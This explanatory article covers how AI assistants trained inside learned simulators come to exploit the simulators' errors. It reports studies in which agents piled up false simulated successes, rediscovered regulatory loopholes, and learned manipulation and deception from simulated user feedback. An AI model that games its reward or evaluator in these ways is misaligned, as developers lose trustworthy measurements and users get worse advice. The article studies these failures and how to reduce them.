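Selection is still worthwhile here, because an average answer is worth 0. Choosing from 1,000 candidates would raise the winner's true value to 2.3 and its score to 4.6. Selection does harm when the simulator greatly overrates some bad answers. Suppose 2% of answers recommend a plan that is worth −3 but scores 7, and the rest are as before.

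| Candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| 64 | 6.0 | −1.7 |

The bad plan appears in 28% of batches of 16 and 73% of batches of 64, and it is almost always selected when it appears. A developer who saw only the scores would choose the largest batch size, which produces the worst advice.

### How training repeats the selection

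Reinforcement learning applies this kind of selection over and over. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the assistant makes several attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets an advantage,

A = (r − μ) / σ,

where r is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. The next group comes from the updated assistant, so an overrated plan that starts out in 2% of answers can become more common with each round. This requires no knowledge of the simulator and no intention to deceive it.

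One simulator error changes the advantage of every attempt in the group. If the simulator reports that two of eight attempts succeeded, but one of those two really failed, that attempt gets an advantage of 1.62 and training reinforces it. With correct rewards, it would get −0.35, and the one real success would get 2.47 instead of 1.62. If the simulator wrongly reported success for all eight, every advantage would be zero and these rewards would not change the assistant.

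The assistant learns to give the kind of advice that the simulator overrates. If simulated people carry out confidently worded plans more reliably than real people do, the assistant learns to sound confident. If the simulation covers only one year, the assistant learns to recommend plans whose harms come later. For example, a loan that lets someone join a start-up might add 1 to their utility each month for a year, then subtract 2 each month for the next year while they repay it. The loan is worth 12 in a one-year simulation, but −12 over both years.

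### When a simulator reverses the ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition of model exploitation. The reward is fixed, and there are two descriptions of how the world responds to actions, one correct and one from the simulator. Write J(π) for the value of a policy π in reality and Ĵ(π) for its value in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

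J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

A simulator's errors matter only if they change how it ranks policies. Doubling every value would leave the ranking unchanged, but even tiny errors could reverse the order of two policies.

The main theorem is that exploitation is unavoidable if the set of available policies contains some policy and all the policies with nearly the same action probabilities. The two exceptions are when the simulator ranks all the policies correctly despite its errors, and when all the policies have the same value, either in reality or in the simulator. Limiting the choice to nearly optimal policies, or to policies that almost always take the same action in a given situation, does not prevent exploitation.

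The proof compares the direction of policy change that raises the real value fastest with the one that raises the simulated value fastest. If these directions differ at some policy, some small change raises the simulated value and lowers the real one, and the policies before and after that change are the pair in the definition. If the directions agree throughout even a small region, the mathematical form of the value function implies that the real and simulated values rank all policies the same way.

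The theorem does not strictly cover language models, because it assumes a finite number of situations and that the response to each can be adjusted independently, which a network cannot do for every prompt. But the argument about directions also applies to small changes in a network's weights, so an update that raises the simulated value can lower the real one.

A simulator's errors will not necessarily be exploited if developers use it only to choose among a few finished assistants. A rough simulator might rank three assistants correctly, even if a fourth trained against it would learn to exploit its errors.

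An assistant exploits the simulator when it recommends a plan because the simulator misses how the plan will fail. In reward hacking, a related failure, the simulator predicts the outcome correctly but the reward is wrong. For example, the evaluator might rate a plan highly even though the simulator predicted that it would fail. A better simulator would not prevent this.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that any case of exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking by choosing a suitable wrong reward. However, not every case of reward hacking can be rewritten as exploitation. If the reward depends only on which action someone takes, a wrong reward can change the ranking, but false predictions about what happens next can't.

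The two problems also differ for finite lists of policies. Apart from some degenerate cases, there is always an imperfect reward that is useful and never reverses the true ranking, but there is no such guarantee for simulators. The counterexample that proves this is less worrying than it sounds, because every possible simulator ranks its three policies correctly, which leaves no room for exploitation.

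### The safe horizon

Small reversals may not matter, so the same work introduces a tolerance, ε. A reversal counts only if reality prefers one policy by more than ε and the simulator prefers the other by more than ε. Let δ be the largest share of probability misplaced in one step, written d earlier. With the same rewards from 0 to 1, the exact form of the simulation lemma gives a safe horizon,

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

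No reversal can exceed ε if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most H. The effective horizon is the total discounted weight of all future steps, not a point at which the simulation stops.

If the tolerance is 1, the reward for one perfect step, the safe horizon simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ steps, which is 11 for δ = 0.01 and about 4 for δ = 0.1. For career advice with monthly steps and an effective horizon of five years, or 60 steps, δ could be no more than 1/59², about 0.03%. Raising the tolerance to 6, a tenth of the largest possible total reward, would raise this limit to only 0.19%.

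Beyond the safe horizon, the theorem allows a large reversal but doesn't show that training will find one or that any reversal it finds will be large. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* includes two small examples, both with an effective horizon of 10, in which the simulator with the larger worst-case error (δ) was much less exploitable. With δ = 0.81, the largest reversal was 0.66, against a limit of 8.79. With δ = 0.64, it was 4.35, against a limit of 8.52. Both examples have only three states, so they provide little evidence of how large the problem is in practice.

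### Agents trained inside simulators

The concern is older than language-model simulators. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the term "model exploitation" became established after work by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and by Janner and colleagues in 2019. Learned simulators are least certain where they have little data, and an agent that trains only inside one cannot use real trial and error to correct the mistakes.

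The most direct measurement with a language model comes from *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used WebShop, the online shopping test, and a simulator released by Li, Wang and colleagues. They trained a small Qwen model to shop using GRPO, with eight attempts per task. The simulator wrote the web pages and predicted whether each purchase met every requirement, and this prediction was the reward. To find the simulator's mistakes, the researchers replayed the agent's actions in the real test shop.

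The simulator wrongly reported success in 37 of 1,024 attempts after 30 updates and in 131 after 75. False failures stayed between 8 and 12. The increase in false successes is unlikely to come only from the agent completing more purchases, which gives the simulator more chances to make mistakes. Between updates 30 and 60, the agent's real success rate rose by about two thirds, while false successes roughly tripled.

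Training can produce this imbalance by making wrongly approved attempts (false successes) more common and wrongly rejected ones (false failures) rarer. But in a set of household tasks that Mao and colleagues also replayed, false failures outnumbered false successes by 97 to 45.

Exploitation slowed the agent's progress but did not reverse it. After 150 updates, the agent trained in the simulator succeeded in 56.5% of real tasks, up from 29.5% after 30 updates. An agent trained in the real shop reached 63.5%.

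Simulated rewards seem to be an important part of the problem. Mao and colleagues continued training from one checkpoint on simulated pages, using either simulated or real rewards. The agent reached 51.0% with simulated rewards and 60.0% with real ones. In another experiment, they corrected rewards in half of the groups. Correcting only false successes gave 60.5%, compared with 45.0% without correction. Correcting both kinds of error gave only 55.0%, which suggests that luck can shift a result by several points, since most of these results come from a single training run.

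An agent can also exploit a simulated person. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports training a customer-service agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, set to either a low temperature, which makes a model's replies more predictable, or a high one. The agent earned more reward with the predictable customer. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, the score on shop tasks of the agent trained with the predictable customer peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. Its score did not fall when DeepSeek played the customer.

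In *LOGIGEN*'s training method, the reward depends on whether the company's database ends up in the right state, so an agent cannot earn it just by sounding convincing. The agent trained with the more predictable customer earned a higher reward in training, but its performance declined when GPT-4.1 played the customer. The agent trained with the more varied customer kept its performance with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the other one. One hypothesis is that the first agent learned phrases that got extra hints from DeepSeek, which played the customer in training. The decline with GPT-4.1 is better evidence of this exploitation than the higher training reward, which could simply mean that a predictable customer is easier to serve.

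Testing an agent with a different simulator is an easy way to detect whether it exploits errors in the one it was trained with, unless both simulators share those errors. *MIMESIS* (2026) recommends judging user simulators partly by how well agents trained with them perform elsewhere. Agents trained with its purpose-built simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulator when tested with each of nine simulated users that neither group had encountered. For similar reasons, Suh and colleagues used different language models as judges in training and in testing. They also cite earlier work in which models trained on simulated user feedback learned targeted manipulation and deception.

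### Can the assistant predict its simulator's verdict?

Some surprising strategies don't come from simulator errors. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in 72 simulated institutions, with Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator. Thirty-two of the institutions reproduced real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. In one, the model earned points for cheap air travel. It proposed "hidden city" tickets, where a traveler books a connecting flight and gets off at the connection, and advised taking only hand luggage so that no bags would go on to the final stop.

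The model rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes. If such strategies would also work in reality, the fault lies in the scoring rule, not the simulator, and this is reward hacking. But high scores could also come from peculiarities of Gemini. To test this, Liu and colleagues formed 441 pairs of plans written for the same prompt, one that had scored points and one that had not. They asked the policy model which plan would score higher, presenting each pair in both orders. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. Its accuracy was 66.0% when the successful plan came first and 41.5% when it came second, so it tended to pick whichever plan came first.

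Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was not simply exploiting the simulator's preferences. The evidence is weak, because exploitation doesn't require prediction. In the example with 16 answers, selection favors overrated answers even though nobody can predict the errors. It is also unclear from the description of the test whether the trained model or the original answered.

Other results from the study are more convincing. About 91% of the strategies the model found matched a real loophole, which would be unlikely if the strategies relied on Gemini's peculiarities. Human annotators also judged Gemini's reading of the plans reasonable in 89.8% of their ratings. Training could still have rewarded some plans that Gemini misread, since about a tenth of the ratings did not find its reading reasonable.

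### Penalties, short rollouts and limits on drift

Pessimistic training lowers the score of advice whose consequences are uncertain. Developers can run several simulators and subtract some multiple of their disagreement from the average score. Suppose five simulators score one piece of advice 9, 8, 5, 2 and 1, and another 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3. The first has the higher average, 5 compared with 4. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves the first with 1.8 and the second with 3.4, so the assistant learns to give the second.

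Some methods go further and end the rollout early. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes MOReL, a 2020 method that sends the simulation into a state it cannot leave whenever it reaches a highly uncertain step. The agent then gains nothing by exploring states where the simulator is unreliable.

Disagreement between simulators doesn't reveal the errors they share. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance between simulators reflects only 40% of the error variance. A heavy penalty for disagreement could also teach the assistant to recommend staying in a steady job too often, since simulators will probably disagree more about joining an unusual company.

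The safe horizon is also a reason to use shorter rollouts, but the assistant can exploit these by leaving costs until after the rollout ends, as in the loan example. Developers could subtract the remaining debt at the end, or ask a model to estimate everything that happens later, but training could then exploit errors in that estimate too.

Developers can also limit how far the assistant drifts from the model it started as. The usual method subtracts β times the KL divergence between the new and old models from the reward. If training found the best possible trade-off, the probability of each answer would be proportional to

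original probability × e^(score/β).

The overrated plan from the table makes up 2% of answers at first. With the looser limit, β = 1, it would grow to 89%. With β = 5, it would reach only 7%, but the average true value of the other answers would rise by just 0.2, compared with 1 when β = 1. The penalty limits real improvements as well as exploited errors because it applies to both in the same way.

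Experiments also suggest that such a limit is not enough. Mao and colleagues used one with a weight of 0.01, and false successes still more than tripled. Liu and colleagues tried several restrictions in three of their simulated institutions, where the model found 70% of the loopholes on average after unrestricted training. A drift penalty made little difference. Reducing the randomness of the model's answers worked best, but the model still found 57%. These loopholes were in the institutions' rules, not errors in the simulator. Neither study tested a wide range of penalties against simulator errors, so a stricter limit might work better.

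### Correcting the simulator as the assistant changes

A simulator that is accurate before the assistant is trained can be inaccurate for the advice the assistant gives afterwards. Suppose the simulator is wrong about only one plan, which makes up 1% of its test cases. If training raises that plan to 50% of the assistant's advice, the average error becomes 50 times as large, though the simulator has not changed. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, call the largest such ratio the coverage constant. Their guarantees weaken in proportion to this constant and fail if the assistant reaches situations the data do not cover.

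The natural remedy is to collect real outcomes for what the assistant now recommends and retrain the simulator on them. A simpler version keeps the simulator unchanged and corrects some of its rewards. Mao and colleagues took the agent after 75 updates in the simulator and trained it for 45 more, using the real shop to check a quarter of the groups. The agent reached 61.0% when they chose the groups where a check was likely to change the advantages most, compared with 53.5% when they chose groups at random and 51.5% with no checks.

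To choose those groups, the method uses a small classifier to estimate each attempt's chance of real success. It then calculates how much the advantages would change if the outcomes matched these estimates. It skips a group in which all eight reported successes are probably false, because correcting them would leave all the rewards equal.

The benefit was smaller in other tests. When Mao and colleagues trained from scratch with three random seeds, targeted checks beat random ones by an average of 2.5 to 3 points. With a different training method and 500 tasks held back for a final comparison, the lead was 2 points, which could be due to chance.

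Using the real shop for entire tasks also helped. The agent trained there for 30 updates, then did a random half of the remaining groups in the simulator. It reached 68.5%, compared with 63.5% from training only in the real shop. This schedule still ran 60% of all groups in the real shop.

Dann and colleagues go further by training the simulator specifically to resist exploitation. They look for the simulator M̂ that minimizes its largest error about the value of any policy:

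min over M̂ of max over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|,

where M is the real world. This is a game between a simulator and a policy that tries to expose its errors. The objective ignores inaccuracies that don't affect any policy's value. If a television in the background shows static, for instance, the simulator can leave the static out.

Checking every policy directly would be impractical, so the method works in rounds. A critic network learns to measure how far the simulator's predictions are from real outcomes, and the simulator trains to reduce that gap. A separate policy earns rewards for reaching situations where the critic finds large errors, and its experience in the real environment provides data for the next round. Dann and colleagues prove that, if values change smoothly from one situation to the next, the simulator's error about any policy is at most a constant times the total error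 that policy could collect.

The researchers tested the method on four control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Each simulator learned from a million steps of experience, and they then trained a new policy only inside it. With the error-seeking method, the new policy came close to the best possible performance on all four tasks. The new policy failed on three tasks when trained in a standard simulator, whose data came from a policy that pursued the task's own reward. Since both simulators learned from the same amount of experience, the difference must come from how the researchers collected and used it. The "real" environment in these tests was also a physics simulator.

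In a separate test on five tasks, the method reduced errors by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 in the situations that matter most, such as when a robot's foot hits the ground. For a swinging pendulum, those errors fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but the average error over all situations rose from 0.055 to 0.076. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would have rejected the simulator that was better in the situations that matter most. However, the standard simulator in this test learned only from the initial data, so some of the improvement comes from better data.

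This approach is hard to apply to personal advice. An experiment with a pole balanced on a cart can be repeated thousands of times, but an error-seeking policy for career advice would deliberately put real people in situations that the simulator predicts badly, and developers would have to wait years for the results. They could instead look for such situations in records of past decisions, but those records would not cover advice that nobody has yet followed.

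## What robotics learned about training in simulation

Robotics engineers have trained controllers in simulation for three decades, because practice on a real robot is slow and can damage it. They call the difference between simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap, or the reality gap. A physics simulator leaves out effects such as worn gears, and simulated sensors give cleaner readings than real ones, so a controller can come to depend on something true only in simulation. Engineers reduce the gap by adding noise to the simulator, varying its settings, fitting it to measurements of the real robot, or finishing the training on the robot itself.

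### Adding the right amount of noise

*Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) tested how much noise a robot simulator needs. The researchers simulated the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, and set the simulator's constants from measurements of the real robot's sensors and wheels. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly copies and alters the more successful controllers, to produce small neural networks that steered the simulated robot around obstacles or toward a lamp. They then copied the networks to the real robot and rated how closely its behavior matched the simulation, on a scale up to 10.

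| Task | No noise | Noise as measured on the robot | Twice that noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Finding the lamp | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

Each figure averages only five networks, and the ratings are subjective, but individual failures make the result more convincing because they show that training can exploit too much noise as well as too little. One network trained without noise always turned exactly 90 degrees and circled the simulated room forever. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it left this path and hit obstacles. Another network, trained with double noise, needed the extra noise to push weak sensor readings over a threshold. On the real robot, it jittered from side to side and barely approached the lamp.

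### Randomizing the settings

Domain randomization means training in many versions of a simulator with different settings, in the hope that reality will resemble one of them. Tobin, Fong and colleagues used it in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017) to train a network that locates an object on a table from one camera image. The simulated images were crude, with random patterns on every surface, random lighting and up to ten irrelevant objects. In real photographs, the network's average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using the network's estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

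The result depended on what the researchers varied. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 surface patterns. Leaving irrelevant objects out of the training images raised the error on real photographs containing such objects from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm. Random noise in the images made almost no difference. The researchers also kept some features close to reality, including the objects' shapes and the camera's approximate position. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually calibrate a simulator first so that its randomized versions cover real conditions.

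### Fitting the simulator and finishing on the robot

System identification means adjusting a simulator until it reproduces the measured behavior of a real machine. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, did this for walking robots. They held a four-legged robot in the air and recorded its legs swinging faster and faster for 20 to 60 seconds. They ran 4,096 simulated copies with different settings and searched for the settings that minimized the average squared difference between simulated and recorded joint positions. The search covered about 49 numbers: the inertia, damping, friction and position offset of each of 12 joints, and one delay for the whole robot.

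Controllers trained in the fitted simulator worked on real robots even though the researchers did not randomize these numbers during training. They did still vary the terrain, ground friction and pushes. The researchers warn against fitting too many numbers at once. If they had also fitted the strength of the motor controller's corrections, multiplying that strength, the inertia and the damping by the same factor would not have changed any movement, so no recording could have revealed the true values.

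Training can also continue on the real robot. Jakobi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which controllers that had evolved in simulation worked badly on a real Khepera robot. A few more generations of evolution on the robot itself produced reliable controllers.

### Whether the best agent in simulation is the best in reality

Developers also use simulators to choose between finished controllers. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues measured how well this works for robots that navigate a room. They scanned a laboratory in 3D and loaded the scan into Habitat, a simulator used in a public competition that year. Nine navigation agents with different sensors and training then attempted the same routes in the laboratory and in the simulator. The 405 real attempts took 40.5 hours.

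The sim-versus-real correlation coefficient (SRCC) is the Pearson correlation between the agents' scores in simulation and in reality:

SRCC = Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √(Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)² × Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)²).

Here sᵢ is agent i's score in simulation, rᵢ is its score on the robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages. An SRCC near 1 means agents with higher simulated scores also do better in reality, and an SRCC near 0 means simulated scores do little to predict real ones. A simulator whose scores are 20 points too high for every agent can still have an SRCC of 1.

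With the competition's settings, the SRCC for success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely.

One cause was a flaw in how Habitat handled collisions. An agent that hit a wall slid along it, as characters do in many video games, while the real robot stopped. Agents learned to take shortcuts by sliding. Habitat also measured each slide as a straight line, even if that line passed through a wall, so some routes counted as shorter than the shortest possible route.

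Kadian and colleagues tested 11 levels of noise in the agents' movements, each with sliding on and off, and found the highest SRCC with sliding off and no noise. The competition had also used no noise, so the improvement came from turning off sliding.

| Measure | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| SRCC for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| SRCC for a score that also rewards short routes | 0.603 | 0.875 |
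| Pairs of agents in the wrong order by that score, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

The results for individual agents suggest that some had learned to exploit the flaw. With sliding on, the simulator overrated the three agents trained with sliding by an average of 0.16 on the route score, which runs from 0 to 1, and the other six by 0.08. However, the three did slightly better than the others on the real robot (0.61 compared with 0.55). They had also trained without noise, so comparing the two groups does not isolate the effect of sliding. Even the flawed simulator gave its highest score to the agent that did best on the real robot, but by a margin of only 0.01, compared with 0.06 after the correction.

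The best simulator for testing may not be the best for training. Noise lowered the SRCC in tests, perhaps because the noise model did not match the robot. But for all three sensor types, the agent trained with full noise did better on the robot than the one trained with half the noise.

The 0.844 figure is probably optimistic, because Kadian and colleagues chose the settings using the same nine agents and room. Even without that problem, the 95% interval with nine agents would be roughly 0.41 to 0.97.

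### Simulators without equations

Some developers now test robots in video models, which learn how things move from data instead of using equations written by engineers. This makes them closer to consequence simulators. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a model that predicts camera images from a robot's planned movements. Compared with more than 1,600 real trials, the model ranked eight versions of a controller accurately but underestimated their success rates. Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere, and each episode lasted only eight seconds.

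The researchers also measured how serious the ranking errors were. For each controller, they took the largest real difference in success rate between it and any controller that the simulator had wrongly ranked above or below it, then averaged these differences across all controllers. If the simulator's only mistake among the eight controllers is to swap two whose real success rates differ by 4 percentage points, the result is 2 × 0.04 / 8 = 0.01. Unlike a count of reversals, this measure treats a swap between near-equals as a small error.

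Results in other recent simulators correlate strongly with real-world results. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with a real-robot leaderboard across eight controllers. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, with less certain results for opening and closing things.

Learned simulators can overestimate or underestimate how well a robot performs. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline models often showed a robot completing a grasp that had failed, much as the simulated web shop reported false successes. Additional training reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points. In *PrimeSim* (2026), the comparison model underrated the three best of eight controllers by 12 to 18 points, which would make it hard to choose between them. Both studies measured these errors against another simulator instead of a real robot.

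A simulator that matches real results for a few controllers may not match them for new ones. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar controllers may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulator. Training against the simulator is likely to produce such a controller.

### Randomizing and fitting language models

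An engineer who is unsure how slippery a floor is can try every plausible value, and the true one will probably be among them. A language model has no such setting, and although developers can vary its prompt, its persona or the model itself, they don't know whether any of the variations will be close to reality. Suppose staying works out for 80% of people and joining the start-up for 70%, but ten versions of a simulator put the rate for joining between 82% and 90%. An assistant that does well in all ten will recommend joining, which is the worse choice. Pessimistic training would hardly help, because the ten versions largely agree.

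Tobin and colleagues also knew the correct answer for every image, because the simulator set the object's position and changing the table's pattern could not move it. When a language model simulates the results of advice, a new prompt can change the outcome, and developers have no correct answer to compare it with.

Randomization is simpler when it leaves the right answer unchanged. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies it to AI agents that use software tools by adding noisy text, irrelevant tools, misleading descriptions and temporary errors. A misspelled request, for example, usually still requires the same tool. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that textual noise and distractions in training helped agents keep their performance in unfamiliar domains. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, propose adopting the robotics framework more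 generally, with separate tests for gaps in what an agent observes, what it can do, how the world responds and what earns a reward.

Varying simulated people is harder. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) described conversations with 19 measurements, such as message length and how often the user objected, and scored how well groups of conversations covered the range of real behavior. In retail customer service, groups of real conversations scored 0.61 and the standard simulator scored 0.05. Asking a language model for ten different personas raised the score only to 0.10. In programming tasks, the ten personas scored 0.35, lower than the standard simulator's 0.57.

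Fitting the personas to real conversations worked much better. The researchers wrote a program that generates personas and had a language model revise it repeatedly. They selected versions whose simulated users resembled real users and covered more of the real users' behavior. This raised the retail score to 0.60. A search that began with only polite and patient personas also produced a wide range of behavior, so the variety seems to come from the data.

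The researchers then trained one agent on conversations with both the fitted personas and the standard simulator, and another on the standard simulator alone. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the first agent completed 36.4% of tasks and the second 29.5%. This difference could easily be due to chance, although it looked larger when the researchers adjusted for the task. The first agent also took unwanted actions less often (10.2% compared with 18.6%).

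Suh and colleagues found a similar pattern on their benchmark of real requests. An assistant trained with a basic role-playing simulator won 55.4% of comparisons with the untrained assistant. The win rate rose to 61.3% with a simulator that used varied personas, and to 68.4% with one trained on real users' messages.

These methods fit a model to how people talk, which chat logs record immediately. Fitting one to what happens after someone acts on advice requires records of outcomes, and several explanations can match the same records, as with the robot's joints. The 86% success rate among past joiners could arise whether joining suits everyone equally or mainly suits people with savings.

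### Slow failures and rank agreement

A bad controller usually fails within minutes, and an engineer can return the robot to the start and try another controller on the same route. Nobody can test two pieces of advice on the same person in this way, so developers would have to compare assistants on separate groups. If one assistant led to good outcomes for 60% of people and another for 65%, a study would need nearly 1,500 people per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The results might take months or years, by which time developers would probably have replaced both assistants. Further training on real consequences would involve the same delay.

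Rank agreement is easier to carry over because it requires only scores for the same assistants in simulation and in reality. Suh and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison. The last column shows how often people preferred each assistant to the untrained one.

| Assistant | Score with role-playing simulator | Score with a new simulator trained on real messages | Preferred by people |
|---|---|---|---|
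| Untrained | 68.5 | 61.1 | – |
| Trained with role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Trained with simulator based on real messages | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

The role-playing simulator showed a gain of 20 points that people did not notice. It also showed almost no difference between the two trained assistants, although people preferred the second in 57.3% of direct comparisons. The new simulator, which neither assistant had trained with, showed a clear difference between the two but still overstated the first one's improvement. The people worked only on writing tasks, while the simulated conversations covered a wider range, so the difference in tasks may explain some of the disagreement.

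Three assistants are too few for a useful correlation. A larger test should include assistants trained against the simulator being tested, since they are the most likely to have learned to exploit its flaws, as simulated robots did when they learned to slide along walls.

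## Grounding the simulator in data, tools and domain models

Grounding a simulator means making its predictions depend on something outside the language model. The model can look up facts, run code or pass the question to a specialized program such as a tax calculator, and developers can train it on what really happened. Each method corrects different errors. In the original start-up example, a simulator valued the advice to join at 5.5 when the true value was 2.16. Its estimate was too high because it assumed that everyone accepts and left out the 2% who suffer a severe loss, and even a perfect tax calculator would not correct those mistakes.

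### Looking things up

Retrieval uses a search query to find documents, which the simulator reads before making a prediction. In the start-up example, these could include news of recent layoffs, statistics on how often young companies fail (a base rate) and accounts by people who left similar jobs. Retrieval supplies missing facts, but the language model still has to infer what they imply.

*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval in a simulator for agents that operate a computer. The agent proposes several actions, such as clicks. The system searches a library of over 30,000 tutorial excerpts, and a language model sorts the results by relevance. The simulator uses the most relevant excerpts to write out what would follow from each action, then ranks the predicted outcomes. The agent takes the action with the top-ranked outcome.

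In desktop applications, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 38.5% of tasks with R-WoM, 31.2% with an earlier simulator that had no tutorials, and 27.8% with tutorials but no simulator. The differences were smaller on websites, where it completed 34.6% with R-WoM, 31.9% with the earlier simulator, and 32.8% with tutorials alone. The earlier simulator became less useful beyond two simulated steps, and R-WoM beyond about three. Retrieval may not explain all of the improvement, because R-WoM also compares rollouts with each other, while the earlier simulator scored each one separately.

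Tutorials existed for these tasks. For desktop tasks that had none, Mei and colleagues had a language model write tutorials from recordings of other tasks. On those tasks, the method's lead over the best alternative was 2.4 points, down from 7.3 with the same Claude model. Retrieval can also return the wrong page, as when a request to calculate employees' ages from their birthdays returned instructions for formatting dates.

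Several studies measure how much search improves forecasts of public events. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) saved what four search services returned while 150 prediction-market questions were still open, so the results could not include later information. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a dated news archive and the ability to run code. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested a system that chooses its own searches, and *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) covered soccer matches. The reductions in error are easier to compare across studies than the scores, which depend on the questions and on how many outcomes each question has.

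| Test | Brier score without search | With search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues, average of four models | 0.274 | 0.225 | 18% |
| Ye and colleagues, average of 12 models | 0.762 | 0.625 | 18% |
| *AIA Forecaster* | 0.116 | 0.085 | 27% |
| *LLM-SoccerArena* | 0.535 | 0.512 | 4% |

Search quality matters a great deal. In Tao and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 0.212 and 0.255 depending on the search service. That range is wider than the gap between the best and worst of the four models using the same service. A poor search may be worse than none. *FutureSim* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 did much worse than the reference forecast, with a strongly negative skill score, when it made only one search query. *TimeSeek* (2026) also reports cases where models did better without search.

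*AlphaBet* divides a forecaster's avoidable error into an information gap and a reporting gap. In the start-up example, a simulator that has no information about a user's savings should predict a 70% chance of success. If it predicts 80%, its Brier score is on average 0.05 worse than the best possible. The missing information accounts for 0.04 of this (the information gap), and poor use of the information it had accounts for 0.01 (the reporting gap). Retrieval mainly reduces the information gap.

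Current models seem to lose more accuracy by missing information than by misreading it. Tao and colleagues examined the forecasts that trailed the market most and attributed nearly three times as much of the shortfall to missed public information as to misreading. For one album, every search service returned first-week sales projections of at most 46,000, while market odds implied that sales would almost certainly exceed 50,000. The album sold 61,000. Models also misread information they found. One question asked whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week when limits allowed at most 226. Three models put the probability at 43% to 60%, while the market put it at 6%. A language model identified the causes of the shortfalls after being given the outcomes, so it may have overrated facts that look decisive only in hindsight.

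### Biased and planted text

Retrieved text can make a forecast worse if it is one-sided. Suppose 70% of people who join start-ups do well, and they are three times as likely as the rest to write about how it went. Then 87.5% of the accounts online would describe a success, and reading more of them would make the simulator more confident without making it more accurate. Accurate pages can also mislead a model. In Tao and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 5 treated undated pages about a 2018 win as evidence about an upcoming match.

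A company that wants recruits also has a reason to plant favorable claims. Suppose half of all start-ups have enough money for the next year, and all of these say so. If 10% of the others falsely make the same claim, a start-up that makes it has a 91% chance of being well funded. If 80% of the others do, the chance is only 56%. A simulator that takes the claim as fact would put the chance at 100% in both cases. Training could then teach the assistant to recommend whichever companies advertise themselves best. Published accounts or court records would be safer sources than a company's own website, though few small companies have to publish much.

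### Running code

A simulator can hand over calculations to a program that takes the rules, the current situation and an action, and computes the exact next situation. If someone has $30,000 in savings and a new job leaves them $2,000 short each month, a budget program will calculate that the money lasts 15 months. It will also apply the rent the same way every month, which prevents the arithmetic and copying errors that build up over long rollouts. But it can't detect a wrong input. If the monthly shortfall is really $3,000, the money will last only 10 months.

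A language model can also write the whole simulator as code. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, points out that people can inspect, rerun and test such a program separately from the model that wrote it. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and five recorded matches, and had it write the game in Python. Whenever the program failed to reproduce a recorded move, they sent Gemini the error message and had it fix the code. A search algorithm then chose moves by using the finished program to look ahead, and it matched or beat Gemini choosing moves directly in nine of ten games.

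The programs were accurate for all five games in which players can see everything. Hidden information and complicated rules made accuracy harder to achieve. After 500 calls to the language model, the program for the card game gin rummy still predicted only about three quarters of new moves correctly. It did well against Gemini, which the researchers attribute to Gemini being very weak at gin rummy. When the recordings never revealed the hidden cards, the code for working out what they might be passed fewer than 10% of its tests on new gin rummy games. Career advice also involves hidden facts, such as how much money a company has left, and recordings would rarely reveal them.

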